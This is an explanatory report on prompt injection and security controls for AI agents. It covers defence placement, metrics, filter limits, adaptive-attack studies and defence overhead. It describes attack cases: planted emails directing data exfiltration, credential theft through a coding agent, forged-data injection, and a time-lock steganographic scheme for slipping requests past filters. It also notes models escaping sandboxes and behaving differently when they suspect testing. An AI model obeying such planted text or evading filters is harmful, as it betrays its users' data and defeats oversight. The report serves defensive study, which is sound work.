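# Practical limits on security controls for AI agents

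## What are the controls, and what can rule one out?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and deciding on the next step. It can open a mailbox, find a meeting invitation and decline it, instead of just explaining how, as a chatbot would. The model itself only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are requests to do something outside itself, such as fetch a page or send an email. The harness, which is the software around the model, passes it text, runs its tool calls and can block them. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly describes an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as a generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

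Agents need security controls because they hold their users' permissions and read text that strangers write. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent may be able to steer it. An agent can also do harm without an attacker through an overeager action, a harmful step it takes to finish the user's task without the user's authorisation. For example, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes models escaping a sandbox, the isolated environment around them, to complete a task.

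In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the comments NIST received and found that security worries are a barrier to adoption. Yet many defences that work in research papers never reach a product. Knowing where in an agent's work a defence can act helps explain why.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the unread messages. One of them comes from an attacker and contains a line telling the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The scenario comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about an agent that operates a web browser. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide an agent's work into six steps, and the email task runs through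 them like this:

1. The harness gives the model its opening text: the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's request.
2. Some harnesses add stored material, such as documents from a company database.
3. The model may reason in writing about what to do. Here it would conclude that it needs the unread messages.
4. The model writes a tool call asking for those messages.
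5. The harness runs the call on the mailbox, using the user's access rights.
6. The messages come back, the harness adds them to the model's text, and the loop returns to step 2.

The trouble starts on the next pass, when the attacker's line is in the same stream of text as the user's request. If the model treats that line as an instruction, its next tool call searches for tax documents and the one after that sends them. Both calls are well formed, run under the user's own credentials, and resemble the calls an email assistant makes all day.

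This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that makes the agent act for the attacker. Wang and colleagues trace it to a missing separation of privileges. The harness puts markers between the system prompt, the user's request and the tool results, but the model processes all of it as one sequence, and nothing in that sequence forces the model to take instructions only from the permitted parts.

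The email case is an indirect injection, because the planted text arrives in content that the agent reads. A direct injection arrives through the user's side of the conversation. The user is usually the attacker, but not always. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked the employee to run it. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so on nearly every try. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the instruction came from the user.

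Real injections can look like routine email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes one that outside researchers had reported the year before. It looks like a follow-up about restructuring materials, but it mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and submit them to a compliance system. Criminals have also adopted the technique. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at both human readers and their AI assistants.

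### Where a defence can act

Before the assistant is given access to a mailbox, a developer can train the model to rank the system prompt and the user above anything that arrives through a tool, and can run practice attacks against it. OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model that writes an injection, receives a simulation of how the browser agent would respond, and revises the injection. The company then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. After such training, the assistant should treat the tax-document line as part of a message and continue summarising.

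Screening acts at step 6, before the returned messages reach the model. A classifier, meaning a model that sorts text into suspicious and harmless, can flag the attacker's email so that the harness drops it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier of this kind (Microsoft, 2025). Screening can also mark the text instead of removing it. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique can put a special character between all the words of an outside document, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to follow commands in text marked this way. Screening is weak against emails like the restructuring one, because recognising the attack means recognising a lie.

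Between steps 4 and 5, the harness can hold a proposed tool call and check it against the user's request or a written policy. If the user asked only for a summary of their mail, a call that forwards tax documents stands out because summarising doesn't require sending anything. It would stand out much less if the user had also asked the assistant to answer the mail.

The harness can also stop at that point and ask a person for approval. Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Outlook drafts a message, but the user has to approve and send it.

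Whoever sets up the assistant decides its permissions. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, so a summarising assistant should only be able to read mail. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the email attack depends on the agent being able to read messages from unknown senders, reach private data and communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these abilities stops the attack, even if the model is completely deceived.

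Isolation limits what can happen at step 5. A sandbox restricts which files, networks and systems the agent's actions can reach, which matters most for agents that run code. If the assistant ran a script from an attachment inside a sandbox with no network, the script could not send anything out. But the sandbox would not stop the tax documents from leaving through the mail tool, because the agent is allowed to use that tool.

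### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

These defences differ in the kind of assurance they give. A deterministic control is a fixed rule enforced outside the model, such as a blocked network or a missing permission. By Microsoft's definition, it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. A probabilistic control judges each case and can be wrong. Anthropic writes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate." Classifiers are probabilistic controls, and so are the habits a model learns in training.

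Some controls are not clearly deterministic or non-deterministic. A harness can check tool calls against a fixed list, which is deterministic, or ask a second language model whether a call looks right, which is not. Human approval is partly deterministic. The harness can block an email until a person approves it, but the quality of that decision depends on whether the person is paying attention.

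Microsoft prefers deterministic controls where they are available because no wording in an email can change the rule they enforce. That guarantee doesn't cover attacks the rule's designers failed to anticipate. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran in a sandbox that allowed network traffic only to approved destinations, which had to include Anthropic's own servers for the product to work. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key for those servers. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account there. The network rule allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

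### What the measurements mean

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The two rates can differ widely. If an attacker can send the assistant a hundred different emails and needs only one to work, the success rate per email can be low even when the rate per mailbox is high.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes correctly. Researchers usually measure it twice, with and without attacks under way, and call the figure without attacks clean utility. It has to stand beside the attack success rate because there is a trivial way to get a perfect score on security: do nothing. This happens in practice. The authors of *Heads of Security* (2026) tried to fit an existing defence called ASIDE to an open-weight OpenAI model, and every version they trained lost the ability to call tools. An assistant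 in that condition will never forward anyone's tax documents. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, guard against this by also reporting a combined score:

(1 − attack success rate) × clean utility

An agent that does nothing scores zero on it.

Even together, these two figures can miss a loss. Suppose the user asks the agent to translate the attacker's email. A faithful agent translates the planted instruction without obeying it. An agent that silently drops the instruction gets the same attack success rate, even though its translation is incomplete. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) introduces a test that separates the two outcomes, and finds that defences resist injections largely by suppressing untrusted text.

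A defence that sorts cases into safe and dangerous can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions or texts that it blocks or flags, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous ones that it lets through. The false negative rate is easy to confuse with the attack success rate, which can be much lower because an injection that a classifier misses succeeds only if the model follows it and the harness's checks don't stop it.

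Overhead is the extra time, computing or money that a defence adds to a task. Testers usually report it relative to the same agent without the defence, in seconds or in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes and that its provider normally charges for. Low overhead can be misleading. Wang and colleagues found defences that ran faster than the undefended agent because they refused early and left the task unfinished.

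### Three kinds of constraint

A control can do well on some of these measurements and still be ruled out for a given product. Separating the reasons is useful because a larger budget helps with some more than others.

A scientific constraint rules out a control because nobody knows how to build it. The clearest example is a detector that is certain to catch every prompt injection. Microsoft calls deterministic detection an open research challenge, and OpenAI considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, unlikely ever to be fully solved. A company cannot buy such a detector, so it can only set up its agents in ways that don't depend on one.

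An engineering constraint applies when people understand a control in principle but cannot build it within the time, compatibility or reliability that a product requires. Anthropic ran into one with Claude Cowork. In the original design, the whole agent, including the loop described above, ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and file system. The isolation was excellent because no component outside the machine had the authority to grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not run either, so the product froze and could not help the user with the fault. Anthropic moved the loop out and left code execution inside. It judged the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still restricted the files and networks that the agent's code could reach.

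An economic constraint is something that costs more than it saves. The comparison can be written down. Let *p* be the chance of a successful attack over some period without the control, *q* the chance with it, *L* the loss if an attack succeeds, and *C* the full cost of the control over the same period, including the work it prevents. The control pays for itself when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

One possible control is to run every task on the most capable model available. OpenAI expects such a model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would, but adds that using one is "not always feasible or cost-effective". For an assistant that sorts newsletters and cannot send anything, *L* is close to zero and the expensive model is a waste. If the same assistant has access to a company's payments, the expensive model may be worth paying for, even though the technology is the same. *Security-Fidelity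 Tradeoffs* uses decision theory to reach a similar conclusion: the right defence depends on how much harm a hijack would do in a particular deployment compared with the harm of losing a passage of text there.

### Has any defence avoided the trade-offs?

Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defences, collected up to October 2025, and tested eight defences on their own benchmark. The benchmark uses context-dependent tasks, in which the right next step depends on what the agent reads while working and not only on the user's request. None of the eight combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency (the time the user waits). Trustworthiness here covers both security and explainability, the ability to account for why the defence allowed or blocked an action.

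Defences that only rearrange or label the text added little overhead and left the agent about as useful as before, but they improved security only slightly. Those that check or restrict tool calls did much better against blatant attacks, such as a switch to a tool the user never asked for. However, some of them needed extra model calls, and others refused so much that the agent was of little use for complex work. Both groups largely failed against subtler attacks, which leave the choice of tool alone and corrupt a detail such as an account number.

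It is unclear how far these results generalise, because the tests used only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, which is well behind current ones. Weng and colleagues add that the benchmark had few samples and that its makers had not released it. Four of the eight defences work on text and four on tool calls, and none retrains the model. Wang and colleagues call their result a "fundamental trilemma", but eight tests cannot establish that. They show that none of these defences had all three properties, and leave open whether another could.

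Later work has come closer. Weng and colleagues' proposed defence, ARGUS, traces each action back to the evidence behind it before the harness may run it. On their own benchmark of context-dependent tasks, it cut attack success to a low level and kept most of the agent's clean utility, while using moderately more tokens. *Heads of Security*, from October 2026, covers the missing category with a trained defence. On a mid-sized open model from Meta, the defence brought attack success close to zero and matched the undefended model's utility on every benchmark but one. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* is less encouraging, since none of the 48 configurations in that study was both secure and faithful to the text it handled. The trade-off that Wang and colleagues measured is therefore best taken as a fair description of the defences they tested, and the exact trade-off is still changing.

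## Why can malicious text not simply be filtered out?

The obvious defence for the email assistant is a filter that checks every message and drops the ones containing an attack. Ordinary software uses a similar defence against SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a box meant for a name or a search term. Developers remove or neutralise the few characters that the database would treat as the start of a command. This works because the database follows exact rules for separating commands from values, so the developers know which characters matter.

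### No exact boundary to enforce

A language model has no such rules. The harness marks where a tool result begins and ends, but the model learned from examples what such marks usually mean, and it can misinterpret them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models often accepted forged marks that a conventional program would reject as malformed. A defender therefore has no short list of characters to remove.

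Choi and colleagues tried removing a long list of characters. On structured records such as emails and calendar entries, this cut the attack success rate from between 31% and 43%, depending on the model, to 3% or less. But utility fell from above 80% to around 70%, because legitimate web addresses and file paths contain the same characters.

Forged marks are useful to an attacker because a tool result mixes data that the agent can trust with data that it can't. In an email, for example, the mail service fills in the sender's address, but the sender writes the body. In an attack that Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, the attacker writes a body that imitates the trustworthy parts, so the model may mistake a stranger's message for a colleague's. The agent still does what the user asked, but with false information. A filter that looks for instructions misses this attack because the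 injected text doesn't contain any.

The researchers compared the two kinds of attack on simulated office tasks, using GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Of the 935 attacks with planted instructions, 0.2% succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the 108 attacks with planted data. Adding Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, made no real difference to the success rate of the data attacks. It flagged about a third of the planted instructions and none of the planted data. AlignmentCheck, another Meta tool, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, let 94 of the 108 data attacks through. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of them.

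GPT-5.2 is trained to resist planted instructions, and the training evidently works against them. It teaches the model to separate instructions from data, which doesn't help when the attacker forges a boundary inside the data. Some of the gap between the two kinds of attack may reflect how familiar they were, since the 935 instruction attacks came from an existing public benchmark and the 108 data attacks were new. Choi and colleagues think that developers could extend the training to cover forged data. Until they do, a near-zero score on planted instructions is little evidence that a model resists forged data. The researchers also got data injection to work on real coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three companies acknowledged the reports.

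### The same sentence can be honest or hostile

Even if the model always knew who wrote each word, a filter would still have trouble with an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the department head did approve it, the agent should process the refund. If not, the email is an attempt at fraud, even though its wording is the same.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, build a general argument on cases like this. They borrow from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which it happens. A patient's test results may properly go to a doctor and improperly to an employer. Applied to agents, the argument runs roughly as follows:

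1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on its context: who is asking, who receives the result, whose data or interests are at stake, what kind of action it is, and on whose authority the agent would act.
2. An agent that does open-ended work learns part of this context from text that other people write.
3. An attacker can therefore supply a false piece of context which, if it were true, would make the attacker's action appropriate.
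4. In some of these cases the agent has no evidence, at the moment it must decide, that separates the false claim from a true one.
5. In those cases, any policy that stops the attack also blocks the honest request, and any policy that lets the honest request through also lets the attack through.

An attacker can manipulate an agent without lying about their authority. For example, an email can ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client is about to leave. Confirming serves the user if the claim is true, but the agent may have no way to find out in time if it is false.

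The formal version is short. Take one honest situation and one attack that look identical to the agent, and let *p* be the probability that the agent acts on what it reads. Since it has the same information both times, *p* is the same both times. The chance of carrying out the attack is *p*, and the chance of blocking the honest request is 1 − *p*, so

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

and at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more.

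The arithmetic is trivial, and the argument depends on step 4. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not establish that such a pair of situations exists in any particular deployment. An agent can tell the two situations apart through extra verification, such as asking the user, looking up the approval in the company's records, or requiring a cryptographic signature from the department head. They reply that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new ones. That seems right for an assistant that can act freely across all of someone's work. It is much less convincing for an agent with three tools and a database to check against, so the "always" in the title depends heavily on how much freedom the agent has.

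### What the paired emails measure

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails to test existing filters. The emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one email, that clause claims an authority that the user never gave. For example, both emails in one pair deliver a draft supplier agreement, but one says that company policy has already authorised the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other just says that an automated reply would be fine.

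They then ran Meta's two Prompt Guard classifiers on all the emails and measured how well the suspicion scores separated the two kinds. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hostile email a higher score than a randomly chosen email of the other kind. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43, slightly worse than chance, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

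These scores partly reflect the test's design. The researchers excluded the phrases that such classifiers learn to spot, like "ignore previous instructions", and showed the classifiers only the email, without the user's request. But many filters used in practice don't see the user's request either. If an honest email and a hostile one differ only in whether the user authorised what they ask for, such a filter cannot tell them apart.

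Giving a model the user's request as well didn't solve the problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, along with a tool for sending mail and a user request for only something like a summary. The model still replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and about 50% of the neutral ones. False claims of authority therefore explain very little of the failure, which came mostly from the model's tendency to reply without being asked.

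SecAlign, a version of Llama with added training against prompt injection, did worse and replied to more than 85% of both kinds. The training also made the model worse at warning users about attacks. On a separate set of 4,300 emails with cruder injections, neither model sent anything, but when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, Llama flagged 90% of the attacks and SecAlign only 55%.

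None of this is evidence that the problem is impossible to solve. When the user has asked only for a summary, the request is enough to determine the right answer, and a better model could get it right. Another of their experiments suggests how much clear instructions help. They gave agents 100 email threads that each mixed an authorised task with an unauthorised outside message. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also said that outside communication needed sign-off, the rate dropped to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. But real users seldom spell out such limits.

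### A theorem about weak filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter much weaker than the model it protects cannot, in general, catch everything, even when the evidence is there to find. The proof concerns a user who tries to get harmful answers out of a model, but the reasoning also applies to text that a stranger plants.

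The theorem applies to filters that run significantly faster than the model and cannot inspect its internals. For any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a model and an attacker whose prompts make that model produce harmful output, and no such filter can distinguish the attacker's prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but require a long computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

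One candidate puzzle uses a number *n* that is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*, and a random number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* over and over, *t* times in a row. The puzzle's creator knows them and has a shortcut: first reduce the huge exponent 2^*t* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), then raise *r* to that much smaller power.

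The attack then goes like this:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. Language models write by making random choices among likely next words, and the attacker uses the bits of the hidden message in place of the random numbers. Since the bits look random, the prompt looks like any other.
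3. The filter examines the prompt. It has no time for *t* squarings, so it finds nothing wrong.
4. The model works backwards from the words to the hidden bits, performs the *t* squarings, decrypts the request and carries it out.

Step 4 relies on a model that behaves differently from ordinary agents. Ball and colleagues had to construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles, whereas an email assistant does not square large numbers to check whether a message contains one. They concede that the model may be contrived, but reasonably warn that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The theorem shows that nobody can guarantee that a filter that uses little computation will protect every possible model, but it gives no error rate for any existing filter on any existing model.

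The theorem does not rule out a detector that reads the protected model's internal states, or a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone who had a filter that powerful could use it in place of the untrusted model. This objection is weaker for agents, because the company usually trusts its model and distrusts the incoming text. It could pay to run a second copy of the same model as a filter, although text that fools one copy may well fool the other.

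### What happens when the attacker adapts

The practical case against filters came from experiments. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences by attacking each with knowledge of how it worked. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

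The difference lay in the attacker. Many of the earlier tests replayed a fixed list of known attacks, or ran a generic attack program with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which means that the attacker tries something, observes how the defence responds, and revises. They automated this in several ways and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Some of the defences tried to prevent jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, but the results for prompt injection were just as bad:

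- Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking untrusted text, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks and more than 95% of the adaptive ones.
- Meta's SecAlign went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of the four filters tested, including Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, failed against more than 90% of attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, failed against 71%.

Many of the successful malicious texts looked like dull office policy. Nasr and colleagues concluded that a filter could not flag them without also flagging a lot of harmless mail. Stacking several filters didn't fix this. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of defense among several, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

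The attackers in this study had big advantages. The automated attack on the filters received each filter's confidence score after every try, which a stranger sending emails would not. The researchers also deliberately put no tight limit on computing, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, regardless of the resources needed. The study is more than a year old, and the models behind the defences are well out of date.

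Adaptive attacks still worked in 2026, at least when they exploited misplaced trust. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them after each failure. The assistant's user had not authorised any replies. The original emails got an unauthorised reply in 0.67% of 150 scenarios, and the revised ones got one in 96.7%. When the best revised emails were sent unchanged to GPT-5.4, they worked in 63.3% of cases. The setup helped the attacker, since the assistant was instructed not to check with the user before sending. Success also meant only that the assistant sent an email, which is much less serious than leaking a password file.

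### How well current agents hold up

Developers have since got much better results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, cites the work of Nasr and colleagues as a reason not to rely on fixed lists of attacks. For agents that operate a web browser, the company used 129 test environments that it had kept out of training, with attacks by professional testers and ten attempts at each. It ran every model without safeguards and then in auto mode, which combines detectors that screen incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With the models reasoning before they acted, the results were:

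| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The results in the last column are serious evidence against the pessimistic view. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.8 fell to an attack in most scenarios, and the safeguards stopped nearly all of these attacks. Robustness also depends on more than capability, since Sonnet 5 did far better without safeguards than the more powerful Mythos 5. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes further than the data, though the article notes that the result of zero breaches holds only with auto mode on. Even taken at face value, zero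 breaches in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true breach rate of about 2%.

Auto mode also does more than filter text. Anthropic's coding tests come closer to isolating the effect of filtering, because they added only the detectors that screen incoming text. With 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, attackers breached 13 scenarios when Opus 5 had no detectors and 4 when it had them. For Opus 4.8, the count fell from 23 to 15. The coding and browser tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that filtering text helps a good deal and that reaching zero breaches also requires checking the agent's actions.

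Outside testers found a similar pattern. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents as of mid-July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03% without safeguards and 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode.

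Anthropic paid for this test, and the ranking of the two companies is less certain than it looks from the numbers. The testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. Its successors may have been more vulnerable to the attacks as a result, or they may already have learned to resist that style of attack. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test did not cover the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results came out. The comparison within each company is more reliable, and there the safeguards clearly helped. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they cut successful attacks by more than two thirds.

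Anthropic also leads on a separate benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers, using attacks that had worked on a range of models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated attempts raised both rates. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

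### What fixed tests leave out

These tests are harder on the model than real life in some ways and easier in others. Anthropic points out that a real attacker doesn't know the target's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. However, the attacker in the coding tests had practised on earlier models rather than on Opus 5 itself, which made the test weaker. Anthropic had previously offered outsiders rewards for attacking its newest model in a live contest, but it was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it published the card.

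Anthropic's card defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result. Planted data contains no instruction, so a model could do very well by that definition and still mistake a stranger's message for a colleague's. Choi and colleagues ran their full agent tests only on GPT-5.2, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used models no newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may well resist these attacks better, but a low attack success rate for planted instructions is not evidence that they do.

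Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. For prompt injection, the worry would be that a model is more likely to follow malicious instructions in a real mailbox than in a staged one.

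## How much time and computing does a defence add?

Checking an agent's actions as well as the text it reads stops many more attacks, but every check takes time and computing. A slow defence makes the agent unpleasant to use when a user is waiting for an answer. The delay matters less when the agent works unattended, but the company still pays for the extra tokens.

### Where the overhead comes from

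Most overhead comes from extra model calls. A defence that uses a second language model to judge every tool call adds at least one call per step. Other defences repeat the agent's work. MELON, for example, runs the agent again with part of its input masked and compares the two runs.

Longer prompts also cost money. A defence called sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, so the model must process more text at every later step. A checker that processes the agent's whole history at every step has the same problem. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, then over 20 steps the checker processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens, although the finished history is only 20,000 tokens long.

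How much of this the user notices depends on whether the agent has to wait. A check on a proposed tool call can't start until the agent has proposed it, and the harness can't run the call until the check has finished. In that case

added time = number of steps checked × time per check

If an agent needs 20 steps of 4 seconds each, the task takes 80 seconds. A 3.2-second check on every step adds 64 seconds, which makes the task 80% longer. The same check on one step in five adds 12.8 seconds, or 16%.

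Some checks can run while the agent is working. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, describe a guard model that examines each web page while a browser agent is still deciding what to do there. The harness waits only if the guard finishes last, so the added time per step is

max(0, time per check − time the agent takes)

The guard ran in parallel with the agents and added essentially no waiting, because its two versions took 2.15 and 3.24 seconds on average while the agents took 5.43 to 7.74 seconds per action. It could run in parallel because it checks the page, whereas a guard that checks the agent's proposed action has to wait for the proposal. Running in parallel doesn't reduce the computing the guard needs, and it saves less time as agents get faster. The newest model behind these agents was Claude 4.5.

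### What a single check costs

The time per check depends heavily on how much text the checker has to write. Language models produce one token at a time, so a verdict alone is much faster than a verdict with reasoning. Checks that use fixed rules don't need a model.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) shows how much the time taken by guards varies for agents that control robots. On harmless tasks, a purely rule-based guard took practically no time. Guards that made one call to a small specialised model per check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task. Guards that used a language model to adapt rules, reason about each movement or hold a debate took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

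For agents that call software tools, *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two guards on the same hardware. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, took 3.75 seconds per step. Meta's Llama Guard 3 checked a step in 0.15 seconds and wrote about three tokens, enough for "safe" or "unsafe". The SAFETY SENTRY guard took 1.57 seconds, which adds 42% to the agent's own time. It wrote about 78 tokens, giving a decision, a reason and, in uncertain cases, a question for the user. The extra second or so may be worth it if a person has to review the case, because the reviewer can start from the guard's reason.

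Very small classifiers are faster still. *AgentRedBench* (2026) includes one that screens a tool's response in about 39 milliseconds on a single core of an ordinary Apple processor. The agent has to wait for this check, but the delay is too short for a person to notice.

Timings for guards are hard to compare across studies. *ToolSafe* (2026), which introduced a guard model called TS-Guard, found that a more elaborate guard, AGrail, took about eight times as long per check as a guard model. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 0.6 seconds per check for its own guard, 34.5% less than TS-Guard, which puts TS-Guard at about 0.9 seconds. But *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 3.9 seconds for TS-Guard. The two groups used different tasks and ran the model on their own equipment, so the measured times depend on the test setup as much as on the guard.

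The added time also depends on the number of checks. An agent guarded by StepGuard needed only 4.22 checks per task on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. The checks took 2.53 seconds in total, or about 7% of the task time.

### What whole tasks cost

Two studies timed complete tasks under several defences. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini on their benchmark of context-dependent tasks. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, with planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The table gives the time per task as a multiple of the time without a defence.

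| Defence | GPT-4o-mini (Wang and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (He and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B (He and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 0.8 | – | – |
| PIGuard | – | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sandwiching | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| MELON | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Task Shield | 3.1 | – | – |
| AttriGuard | – | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| IPIGuard | – | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| CaMeL | – | 14.4 | 7.4 |

Task Shield took the longest in Wang and colleagues' test, at 311% of the baseline time. It is slow because it uses another model to check whether each action serves the user's goal, and the agent waits for the answer. MELON took 192%, and the four defences that only changed the prompt took between 94% and 105%.

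AttriGuard repeats the agent's step. At each step, it does the following:

1. It has a language model rewrite the latest tool result so that the text still informs the agent but no longer gives it orders. For example, an order to send a report turns into a remark that, according to the text, someone ought to send it.
2. It runs the agent's step again on the rewritten history.
3. It allows the original tool call if the agent proposes the same call again. If only the details differ, another model decides whether the call still fits the user's request.

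With the rewriting, the rerun and the occasional judgement, tasks took almost three times as long.

CaMeL and IPIGuard, which both restrict how much untrusted text can influence the agent's plan, were the slowest. He and colleagues measured slowdowns of 3.6 to 14.4 times compared with no defence, but overstate these as one to two orders of magnitude. With CaMeL, the agent running on Gemini also read about 11 times as many tokens as it did without a defence and wrote 28 times as many.

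The same defence can add very different amounts of time and computing on different models. Sandwiching barely slowed GPT-4o-mini but made Llama 70% slower. Llama also produced 70% more text with sandwiching, so the agent probably took extra steps. The finding that prompt changes add almost no time or computing therefore doesn't hold for every model.

Testing under attack can understate how much time and computing a defence adds. An undefended agent that falls for an attack uses time and tokens on the attacker's task, which inflates the baseline. On Gemini, AttriGuard appeared to increase the number of tokens read by only 7%, which He and colleagues attribute to this effect. Their counts also leave out the tokens used by the helper models that rewrite text and judge tool calls.

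Harmless tasks give a better idea of what ordinary users would experience. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that replays the agent's decision after a tool result, replacing either the user's request or the returned text to see which one the next action depends on. On 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the defence raised the average time from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds, the number of model calls from 4.5 to 8.0, and token use to 2.5 times the baseline. The increases were smaller on 560 attacked office tasks, where time rose to 1.9 times the baseline and token use to 2.0 times.

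### When a fast defence is just giving up

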